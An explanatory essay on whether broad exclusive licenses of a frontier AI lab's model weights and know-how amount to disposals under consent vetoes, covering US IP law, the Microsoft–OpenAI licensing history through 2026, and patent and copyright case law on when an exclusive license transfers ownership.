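# Exclusive Model Licenses and Partner IP Rights as Disposals of a Frontier AI Lab's Core Asset

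## What a frontier AI lab owns and what a veto over disposals protects

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Much of the lab's value lies in a few files and in its researchers' knowledge. The lab can sell these assets, which transfers ownership to the buyer, or license them, which lets someone else use them while the lab remains the owner. But a license that is broad, long and exclusive enough may leave the lab as owner in little more than name. This matters most when an outsider, such as a government or a controlling foundation, has the right to block a sale.

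### The parts of the core asset

A frontier AI lab's central asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, says that architecture, training procedures and data also affect how well a model performs. The architecture is the design that determines how the weights turn an input into an output. Training code runs data through that design and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Inference code uses the finished weights to produce answers for users. Anyone with the weights, the inference code and enough chips can use the model without the training data or any help from the lab.

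Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, divide an AI system more finely, into parts that include computing power, data, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and a human layer. Some of these parts don't belong in a lab's core asset. A lab can buy or rent chips like anyone else. Its training data comes mostly from the internet and other public sources, generally without permission, and Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that labs have a strong claim to own it.

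RAND, an American research institute, called a model's weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization in its 2024 report on securing them, because they combine large investments in data, algorithms and computing power in one artifact. Anyone who stole them could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, according to VentureBeat's account of RAND's work, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

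Research know-how consists of the confidential methods by which a lab builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category the techniques a lab uses before and during training, the methods that improve a model afterwards, and the tricks that make a finished model run faster or better. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Know-how is also hard to contain, because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

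Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between acquiring a model's weights and acquiring the know-how to build models. Someone with the weights can run or retrain a working model immediately, without doing any research. Know-how provides no model at first, but it lets its holder build better ones over several generations, given the necessary chips, data and engineers. The researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. An outsider who had learned this method before it was published would have gained no product, but would have had an advantage in every language model they trained afterward. Access to weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so a partner who licenses only the finished model may still pick up a little of the know-how.

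### How the law protects each part

US law recognizes no single property right in an AI system. Lawyers at Sidley Austin, in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), take the system apart and assess each component under ordinary law, with roughly these results:

| Part | Trade secret | Patent | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, while secret | Unlikely | Unlikely, with no US decision squarely on the point |
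| Architecture | Yes, while secret | Possible for a system or method that embodies it | Not for the design, only for code and documents that express it |
| Training and inference code | Yes, while secret | Possible for an eligible method | Yes, where a human wrote it |
| Research know-how | Yes, while secret | Possible for specific technical improvements | Not for the method, only for the wording of a description |

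Trade secret law provides most of the legal protection for unreleased model weights. The owner has to show that the information has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Unreleased weights easily meet the first condition. The second depends on what the lab does, and the usual measures include tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorized extraction and confidentiality agreements. A lab that gives its weights to a partner must also bind the partner to secrecy, or it may lose both the secret and the legal right to protect it.

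This protection needs no registration and lasts as long as the secrecy does, but the owner cannot stop a rival who reaches the same result independently or by reverse engineering. That is a practical worry with AI models, because researchers have shown that outsiders who can query a model can train an imitation on its answers, which is called distillation.

Departing staff are another weak point. In June 2026, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them. Attorneys interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies keep bringing such suits partly because competition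 for engineers is fierce and partly because AI technology has little other intellectual property protection.

Patents add little protection for the weights themselves, since bare numerical values fall outside the categories of invention that the Patent Act covers. Methods are easier to patent, but there are limits. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not eligible for a patent unless the invention improves the machine learning itself. The Patent and Trademark Office has been more favorable to applicants, and in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) it directed examiners to ask whether a claim improves how a computer functions. The disclosure requirement is probably a bigger deterrent than the eligibility rules. An applicant must publish enough for a skilled reader to reproduce the invention,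 and what is published can no longer be protected as a trade secret. Developers commonly patent selected improvements and keep weights, data and know-how confidential.

Copyright is the unsettled part of a lab's ownership. It covers the text of code that people write, but not what the code does. It probably doesn't cover code that an AI agent plans and writes without meaningful human control over the expression, because copyright requires a human author. That requirement is also the first obstacle to copyright in model weights.

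The leading authority is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image that his AI system had made on its own, and the Copyright Office refused. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal. It held that works an AI system creates entirely by itself cannot have copyright, even though the Copyright Act does not define "author", as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case on March 2, 2026, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). That left the ruling standing but did not endorse it. The justices can still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes.

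The picture in *Thaler* had no human author, so the case did not settle how much human input copyright requires. That question may be settled by a Colorado case in which Jason Allen argues that his extensive work with the image generator Midjourney makes him the author of the prizewinning image he made with it. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) describes his request for judgment without a trial, which was still pending in July 2026. The government opposed him in January 2026 in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) and asked for judgment in its own favor.

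Neither case is about weights, so any conclusion about weights is an argument by analogy. The Sidley Austin lawyers argue in Chambers that copyright in weights is unlikely because training generates them and no human authors them. A lab could reply that its engineers chose the data, designed the architecture and steered the training. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) takes the position that prompts alone, however detailed, do not make a user the author of the output, because the model determines much of the expression. Engineers are in a similar position with weights, since they set the conditions and an optimization procedure computes each number.

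Even a lab that won on authorship would face a second objection, because copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation. Henderson and Lemley treat weights as in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. European law has a similar problem with functional material, but it also has a database right that rewards investment and does not require creativity. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* presents that right as a strong candidate for weights. The United States has no equivalent, so a lab might hold a property right in its weights only in Europe.

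A separate dispute is whether weights are copies of the books and pictures in the training data. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the text of the US copyright statute does not resolve it. The answer affects what a lab may owe to authors but does not determine what the lab owns.

### Assignments and licenses

What a US lab owns in its weights is mostly a secret and a set of contracts. The terms used to transfer and license them come from older, more secure rights. An assignment transfers ownership of an intellectual property right. A license permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, and the owner keeps title. Under an exclusive license, only the licensee may use the asset within the licensed scope, which strictly excludes even the owner. Under a sole license, the owner may still use the asset but may not license anyone else. A non-exclusive license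 leaves the owner free to do both. Contracts do not always use these terms this way, and courts have their own tests for when an exclusive license counts as a transfer.

Weights don't fit this scheme well. Henderson and Lemley doubt that there is "even anything to be licensed" if weights have no copyright, since an owner who cannot forbid copying has no permission to sell. They also observe that no developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its model terms, though some accounts had been suspended. Their argument mainly concerns the standard terms that developers attach to models and outputs. A contract negotiated between two companies should be easier to enforce, at least between those companies.

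The substance of a model license depends on whether the lab delivers the weights, though contracts may use the word "license" either way. A customer who sends questions to a model on the lab's servers has permission to use it but never receives the weights. A partner who receives the weights can run the model on its own machines, so if the relationship sours, the lab can sue but can no longer shut off access itself.

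### Who can veto a disposal, and why

A disposal is any act by which an owner gives up an asset or rights in it, though the exact definition depends on the clause or statute. Managers normally decide on disposals, but others can hold a right of consent. Governments often hold special shares, also called golden shares, which carry consent rights over named decisions whatever the shares are worth. A material asset clause in a contract or company charter can also require consent before the company disposes of important assets.

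Several kinds of holder might want a veto over an AI lab's disposals. A government may fear that a strategic technology will pass to a foreign owner or an unaccountable domestic one. A foundation that controls a lab may have a mission that depends on the lab keeping its models. Investors put in money because of the models and do not want the company to part with them cheaply, and a lender may be relying on their value for repayment.

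Formal power in a lab can be separate from money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two classes of stock with no economic rights in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its public offering. Class T belongs to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake, and generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Class F will consist of a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. These classes let their holders choose directors and outvote other stockholders. A disposal veto is narrower, because its holder may have no say in running the company, but the company needs the holder's consent for one listed kind of transaction.

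A veto over disposals can serve two purposes, and its drafters do not always say which they intend. The first is to preserve the asset's value for the owner, by stopping the lab from parting with its best property for too little or giving up its means of earning. A good price can satisfy that purpose, but not the second, which is to keep control over who can run and change the model.

The control purpose matters more for AI models because a recipient can alter them. Henderson and Lemley point out that a model's safeguards become easier to bypass as its developer allows more customization, and that no method reliably prevents harmful modification once weights are openly released. Sharing a model with a partner under contract is much less risky than releasing it on the internet, but the holder of a control veto still has reason to track how many organizations have a copy, whatever they paid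 for it.

The two purposes, protecting value and protecting control, can require blocking different deals. Suppose a lab grants one bank the exclusive right to use its model in banking, through the lab's own servers, for a token fee. The lab has given up value, but it still decides how the model behaves and can switch it off. Now suppose the lab delivers the weights to a partner under a non-exclusive license at full market price. The lab has received full value and can still license the model to others, but a second organization can now run and retrain it. A veto that covered only exclusive licenses would apply to the bank's deal but not the partner's.

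The problem is most acute when a single deal threatens both purposes. In an invented example, the government holds a special share in a lab called Halden. The share's terms forbid Halden to "sell or transfer" its model weights without the government's consent. To raise money for chips, Halden signs a $30 billion license with a cloud company. The company receives the weights and the inference code, along with the exclusive right to run, modify and sell the model forever, which excludes even Halden. Halden does not ask for consent, and its lawyers argue that it has sold nothing because it still holds title. The government answers that the license is a functional sale, a deal that leaves title in place but gives the other side substantially what a buyer would get.

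Most people would side with the government on those facts. The answer is less obvious if Halden may keep using the model, if the license ends after seven years, or if the license excludes the research know-how. Microsoft and OpenAI have bargained over terms of this kind.

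## Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft has paid for rights to OpenAI's technology since 2019, and the two companies have always called the arrangement a license. They have renegotiated almost everything else about it, including which technology it covers, how long it lasts and whether OpenAI may give anyone else the same rights. They have also changed what happens if OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that does most valuable work better than people. The companies announced the recent terms in short lists. Much of the earlier history came out in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies.

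### The 2019 agreement

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Microsoft at first mainly supplied it with computing power through Azure, its cloud business. GeekWire, a technology news site, reconstructed the relationship from more than 200 documents in Musk's suit. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. By June 2019 he had studied how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models and was "very, very worried". Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself, but Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided that OpenAI's work on large language models was a better bet.

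In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, Microsoft received a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The $1 billion paid for the whole package, including a share of future profits, so it is not a price for the license alone. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected the main financial return to come from Azure revenue if OpenAI succeeded.

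OpenAI announced in July 2019 that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. The unusual restriction to pre-AGI technologies became known as the AGI clause. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit at the 2026 trial of Musk's suit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording is almost identical to the definition in OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles.

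Accounts of the clause differ on what would have happened to Microsoft's rights to the models it already had. OpenAI's phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests that Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models but get none to an AGI system. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a harsher rule, under which reaching AGI would void all of Microsoft's commercial rights. On either account, Microsoft would have had no claim to an AGI system, the most valuable technology OpenAI might build.

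The clause also gave OpenAI bargaining power, because until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025).

Microsoft had bargaining power of its own. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, the limited partners (the outside investors in the for-profit arm) had to approve "Major Decisions", such as merging, dissolving or restructuring the company, or paying out money to its partners. Approval required a majority vote, weighted by how much each partner had contributed. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the contributions, so no Major Decision could pass without it. However, it had no seat on the board and no vote in choosing the board's members.

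Microsoft could thus both use OpenAI's technology under license and veto a merger between OpenAI and another company. GeekWire's examples of Major Decisions do not include licensing the technology to a third party.

### GPT-3 and the investments of 2021 and 2023

In September 2020, reports appeared that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied by text the following month, in a message listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," he wrote. He added that OpenAI was still free to release its own work and would continue to offer everyone access to GPT-3 through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to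 the model.

Because Altman was explaining the deal privately to a co-founder who disliked it, his message is good evidence that Microsoft received the model itself and did not depend on OpenAI's servers to use it. It is also good evidence that OpenAI could keep using GPT-3 and selling access to it under the "exclusive" license, which in strict terms looks more like a sole license.

Notes from an October 2020 meeting record Microsoft executives discussing the perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they needed to think about Musk's point of view.

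In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. It disclosed this only in January 2023, when it announced a further $10 billion investment. The three rounds brought its total commitment to $13 billion. Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of this by June 30, 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (Lu, 2026), an article on Microsoft's latest annual figures.

The 2023 agreement also reportedly redefined AGI, so that OpenAI would reach it only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Meeting this financial test would be little evidence that a system can outperform people at work. Willison traces the report to documents that OpenAI gave its investors, which the technology publication The Information described in December 2024.

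Microsoft's share of that total was probably large. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment. California Insider describes this figure as a target that would rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. If the reported definition is right, the AGI clause had become much less of a risk to Microsoft, because OpenAI could not have used it to end the license until its technology could earn enough to pay the early investors in full.

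Testifying about these deals in May 2026, Nadella said, "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," GeekWire reported. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and its own researchers. He therefore wanted to make sure that Microsoft had access to the intellectual property the partnership generated and kept building its own knowledge and capabilities.

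Musk's lawyer also confronted Nadella with an April 2022 email in which Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a small supplier, for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft outgrew it. The email suggests that Nadella wanted the license to let Microsoft build on OpenAI's technology as well as resell its products, and to manage without OpenAI if necessary.

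A crisis in November 2023 showed how much OpenAI's staff mattered to Microsoft, even though it already had a license to the technology. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, and many employees threatened to follow him. Within about a day, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary to hire them. It estimated that matching their pay and the shares they stood to lose would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. Altman returned to OpenAI a few days later, and Microsoft did not have to hire the employees.

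### The October 2025 agreement

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would give up its capped-profit structure, which limited what investors could earn. It planned to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues profit alongside a stated public purpose. The conversion required Microsoft's consent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft's approval rights over Major Decisions covered the conversion. The two companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 and announced the final agreement on October 28.

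*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the terms of the agreement. Microsoft supported the restructuring and held a stake of about 27% afterward, worth roughly $135 billion. The agreement also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. The main change to the license was to set different end dates for different parts of OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032. They included models that OpenAI might develop after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase OpenAI did not define. The agreement thus removed the most important limit of the 2019 license. Microsoft's rights no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware.

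**Research.** Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models and systems, essentially the research know-how described earlier, would last through 2030 or until an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft would therefore lose access to OpenAI's new methods at least two years before losing access to its new models.

**What falls outside research.** OpenAI excluded five things from the research category, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of them:

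- model architecture
- model weights
- inference code
- fine-tuning code, which adapts a trained model by training it further
- intellectual property related to data center hardware and software

A company with these and enough chips can run a model and adapt it to new purposes. OpenAI gave no separate end date for the rights to the items on the list, so they presumably last through 2032, like the rights to the models themselves. The list does not include the code for the first and most expensive stage of training. That code probably counts as research because it is part of a confidential method for building models.

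OpenAI gave models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP, so a model's intended use can determine how long Microsoft has rights to its weights. Microsoft would have rights through 2032 to a model that OpenAI had released, but only until 2030 or verified AGI to a technically identical model that OpenAI kept for its own researchers. OpenAI did not explain how the companies would classify a model that it used internally for a year before releasing it.

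**Exclusivity.** Until AGI, Microsoft's intellectual property rights remained exclusive, and Azure remained the only cloud through which customers could use OpenAI's models by API. The exception was US national security customers, whom OpenAI could now serve on any cloud. OpenAI could develop some products jointly with other companies, but had to keep any resulting API products on Azure. It also gained the right to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if the models met certain capability criteria. The announcement describes this right as new, which suggests that the earlier terms had restricted OpenAI in releasing its own work.

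Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which are limits based on the computing power used in training. OpenAI gave no figures, but said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. It did not explain what would happen if Microsoft crossed one. This term would be unnecessary unless Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's technology to develop its own models, so it is some of the clearest public evidence that the license went beyond reselling OpenAI's models.

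The two companies would keep sharing revenue, each paying the other part of certain sales, until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and in return Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business.

OpenAI would still declare AGI, but the expert panel now had to verify the declaration, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. Reaching AGI would also have reduced Microsoft's rights less than before. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, for example, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, research rights and revenue share then, but it could have kept using OpenAI's models, including the AGI system, through 2032. If the panel had never verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost its research rights after 2030 and kept exclusive rights to the models until the license ran out.

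### Amazon's investment and the April 2026 amendment

Within months, OpenAI made a deal that put this exclusivity in doubt. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon would also become the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

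On February 27 the two companies said in a joint statement that Amazon's investment changed nothing between them. They wrote that Microsoft kept its "exclusive license and access to intellectual property across OpenAI models and products" and that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it stayed the same (OpenAI, 2026). They did not say whether that definition was the one from 2019, the $100 billion test or something newer.

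Under the statement, Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, which treat each request separately and keep no memory of earlier ones. If a customer of a joint OpenAI and Amazon product triggered a stateless call to an OpenAI model, that call would run on Azure. This left Amazon able to host systems that retain information from one step to the next, as agents need to. Frontier would stay on Azure when OpenAI sold it directly. By this stage the companies were defining exclusivity by the type of software connection, and customers might have struggled to tell which products it covered.

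In March OpenAI gave prospective investors a document resembling a stock offering prospectus. In it, OpenAI warned that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to a CNBC report carried by Zawya. The risks OpenAI listed included the possibility that Microsoft might change or end their commercial partnership.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on April 27, 2026, and OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the license is now non-exclusive. OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud, though they ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) describes the change as Microsoft giving up its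 exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models.

In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI products, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. A licensee ordinarily pays the owner for continued use, but under the terms announced so far, Microsoft no longer makes running payments for its license and OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft.

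Microsoft's accounts show how much revenue it receives from OpenAI but do not put a value on the license. Lu reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 30, 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the following quarter, about 11% of the total. The annual figure combines OpenAI's spending on cloud services with its revenue share payments, and Lu notes that Wall Street analysts wanted to know how much came from each. Neither component measures what Microsoft earns by using OpenAI's models in its own products.

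### What the companies have not announced

The biggest gap concerns research know-how, because in April the companies mentioned neither Microsoft's rights to it nor the expert panel. Microsoft may have kept those rights on the October terms, with the panel still able to end them before 2030. The companies may instead have dropped the panel and left 2030 as a fixed end date. Microsoft may also have given up the research rights, since OpenAI described the continuing license as covering only "models and products". The companies said they wanted greater predictability, which is weak evidence that they chose a fixed date over a panel's decision.

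Willison was mostly right to conclude in April that the AGI clause no longer had any effect, because almost nothing in the agreement depends on AGI anymore. The phrase he relied on, that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", applies only to the revenue share. But the license already covered models developed after AGI, and Microsoft has given up the exclusivity that AGI would have ended. The research rights and the compute thresholds, which applied only until OpenAI declared AGI, are possible exceptions. The companies mentioned neither in April.

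The announcements from October 2025 to April 2026 also omit several terms that a lawyer would want in order to judge how close the license comes to a sale. The companies did not say how or when OpenAI delivers new weights, or whether Microsoft may sublicense them or transfer its license to another company. They also did not say who owns a model that Microsoft makes by modifying one of OpenAI's, or whether Microsoft must delete its copies when the license ends.

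None of the terms that the companies have announced is perpetual, and the latest end date is 2032. The table compares the main versions. It omits February 2026 because the companies left the October terms unchanged then.

| Term | 2019 agreement and later rounds | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Commercial license, limited to technology before AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
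| Exclusivity | "Exclusive" license to GPT-3 from 2020, but OpenAI could still use it and sell access | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Research know-how | Nadella sought access to the intellectual property the partnership produced | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not announced |
| Who determines AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Not announced |
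| Effect of AGI on the license | Accounts differ: it ends Microsoft's rights, or AGI falls outside them | Ends exclusivity and research rights, but not rights to models and products | None announced |
| Revenue share | Both companies pay | Continues until verified AGI | Microsoft stops paying; OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap |
| Cloud | Microsoft is the exclusive provider in 2019 | Azure is exclusive for most API access; Microsoft loses first refusal on computing | Azure gets products first, but OpenAI may use any cloud |
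| Microsoft's position as investor | 85% of limited partners' contributions in 2019, with a veto over Major Decisions | Stake of about 27% | Remains a major shareholder |

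## When an exclusive license counts as a transfer of ownership

Calling a contract a license or an assignment doesn't determine whether it transfers ownership. US courts have dealt with mislabeled licenses and assignments since the nineteenth century, usually because a defendant accused of infringement argues that the wrong company is suing. As a rule, only an owner can sue alone, so the court has to decide who owns the right.

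Whether an exclusive license transfers ownership depends on the kind of right, and a license to a frontier model may involve patents, copyright and trade secrets at once. One contract can therefore transfer ownership of the code while the lab keeps its patents.

### Patents and the substantial rights test

The starting point is still the U.S. Supreme Court's 1891 decision in *Waterman v. Mackenzie*. Lewis Waterman patented an improvement to the fountain pen and assigned the patent to his wife, Sarah. In November 1884 she granted him "the sole and exclusive right and license to manufacture and sell" the pens throughout the United States, for 25 cents a pen. Five days later she assigned the patent to the firm Asa L. Shipman's Sons as security for a $6,500 debt, on the condition that the assignment would become void if the couple paid. When Lewis sued two men for infringement in 1886, they answered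 that the patent belonged to someone else.

The Court agreed with them and judged each document by the legal effect of its terms, whatever the parties called it. Lewis's exclusive license covered making and selling but left out the right to use pens that others had made, so it was only a license. The loan document passed the whole title to the lender, even though it was conditional and might have lasted only three years.

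The Court recognized an assignment in three situations: when the owner transfers the whole patent, an undivided share of it, or the exclusive right to make, use and sell the invention in part of the country. Even an exclusive right to make, use and sell two machines in one district could qualify, because it shut out everyone else there, including the patent owner. Lewis's grant covered the whole country but was not an assignment, because it did not include all three rights.

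The Federal Circuit later replaced this checklist with a broader inquiry. *Vaupel Textilmaschinen KG v. Meccanica Euro Italia SPA* (1991) concerned a patented method of making woven garment labels. The inventor, Ruthard Marowsky, had granted his US rights to the Vaupel companies through a series of agreements. He could still veto sublicenses, patent the invention in other countries, receive infringement damages, and take the patent back if Vaupel went bankrupt or stopped production. The court said that judges must determine what the parties intended and "examine the substance of what was granted". It decided that the rights Marowsky kept were not substantial enough to make the deal a mere license, so Vaupel could sue without him.

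Under the substantial rights test, a court treats an exclusive licensee as a patent's owner if the licensee receives "all substantial rights" in the patent, even if someone else still holds title on paper.

The most useful case for a lab is the Federal Circuit's *Alfred E. Mann Foundation for Scientific Research v. Cochlear Corp.* (2010), because the license was very broad. The foundation, which develops medical devices, had given the manufacturer Advanced Bionics an exclusive, worldwide license to two cochlear implant patents for the full life of the patents. Advanced Bionics had the first right to sue infringers, controlled any suit it brought, and could settle on any terms after consulting the foundation. A rival manufacturer, Cochlear, argued that the foundation had transferred so many rights that it no longer owned the patents, and a district court agreed.

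The Federal Circuit reversed that decision because the license let the foundation sue an infringer, and control the case, if Advanced Bionics chose not to sue. A full owner can let an infringer carry on, or "indulge" the infringement, but Advanced Bionics could not do that for long. The court called the owner's retained right to sue the most important factor in the test.

It also described an exception for cases where the owner can sue, but the licensee can end the suit by giving the defendant a royalty-free sublicense. The owner's right to sue is then illusory, and a court may still find a transfer. The exception did not apply to Advanced Bionics because it had to include royalties for the foundation in every sublicense.

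In the opposite situation, *Lone Star v. Nanya* (2019), the chipmaker AMD signed a contract transferring "all right, title and interest" in a group of patents to Lone Star, which makes its money by enforcing patents, but the contract's other terms withheld many of those rights. Lone Star could sue only the companies on an agreed list, and if it sued anyone else, AMD could give that company a license. Lone Star also needed AMD's consent to sell the patents. AMD could go on using the inventions and would receive between 35% and 50% of Lone Star's licensing revenue (Abate and Breen 2020, *The All Substantial Rights Doctrine*). The Federal Circuit held that Lone Star did not have all substantial rights, even though every defendant was on the agreed list, because the test covers the whole agreement.

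The courts have never published a complete list of factors or a formula for combining them. The main ones work roughly as follows:

| Factor | Suggests a transfer | Suggests a license | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Licensee alone decides whom to sue and whom to leave alone | Owner can sue, or can block the licensee's suits | Highest |
| Right to transfer | Licensee can sell its rights to anyone | Owner can refuse the buyer or bind it to the same limits | High |
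| Reversion to the owner | Only on an event such as bankruptcy | On a fixed date before the patent expires | High if the date is fixed |
| Scope | Every use of the invention | One field of use | High |
| Right to sublicense | Licensee can sublicense freely | Owner has a veto or sets the terms | Low alone, but high if it lets the licensee defeat the owner's suits |
| Owner's own use | None | Owner keeps using the invention | Low |
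| Owner's income | A fixed price | A share of royalties or damages | Low |

In deciding whether a license transfers ownership, the patent litigators Abate and Breen rank the right to enforce the patent first, the right to tolerate ("indulge") infringement second or equal first, and the right to sell the patent third. Partial control of lawsuits is not enough. In *Sicom v. Agilent* (2005), a licensee had the exclusive right to sue over commercial infringement, but the Federal Circuit refused to treat it as the owner because it could not sue over non-commercial infringement.

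A fixed end date can prevent an exclusive license from counting as a transfer of ownership, even when the licensee has nearly every other right. In *Aspex Eyewear v. Miracle Optics* (2006), the Federal Circuit found that Contour still owned an eyewear patent it had exclusively licensed, because the license would end before the patent did. The law firm Finnegan describes a similar result for MOSAID. When MOSAID's fixed term ran out, it could finish its pending lawsuits but not begin new ones, and the other rights went back to the original owner, LSI. The court gave LSI ten days to join the suit.

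The owner's continued use of the invention matters much less. Disney had licensed patents on artificial candle flames to Luminara but could still use them and license its own affiliates. The Federal Circuit held in 2016 that this did not prevent a transfer, because the right to practice an invention is different from the right to exclude others. An owner who wants to keep using its invention still has to reserve that right in the contract. Finnegan warns that an owner who grants exclusive rights without doing so may face a claim for infringing its own patent.

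### Copyright

The US copyright statute defines a "transfer of copyright ownership" to include an exclusive license, "whether or not it is limited in time or place of effect", but not a non-exclusive one. An owner can also divide a copyright and transfer each part separately. An exclusive license to distribute a program in Canada for one year therefore transfers ownership of that part for that year. Under patent law's balancing test, the one-year limit alone could make it a mere license.

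In *Fathers & Daughters Nevada v. Zhang* (2018), a film producer sued a man for sharing its film through BitTorrent. The copyright was still registered in the producer's name, but its sales agent had granted a distributor the exclusive right to exploit the film in the United States by almost every means, including over the internet. A federal court in Oregon held that the producer therefore no longer owned the right the man had infringed. The producer still had the rights to show the film on airplanes and ships, but he had not infringed those.

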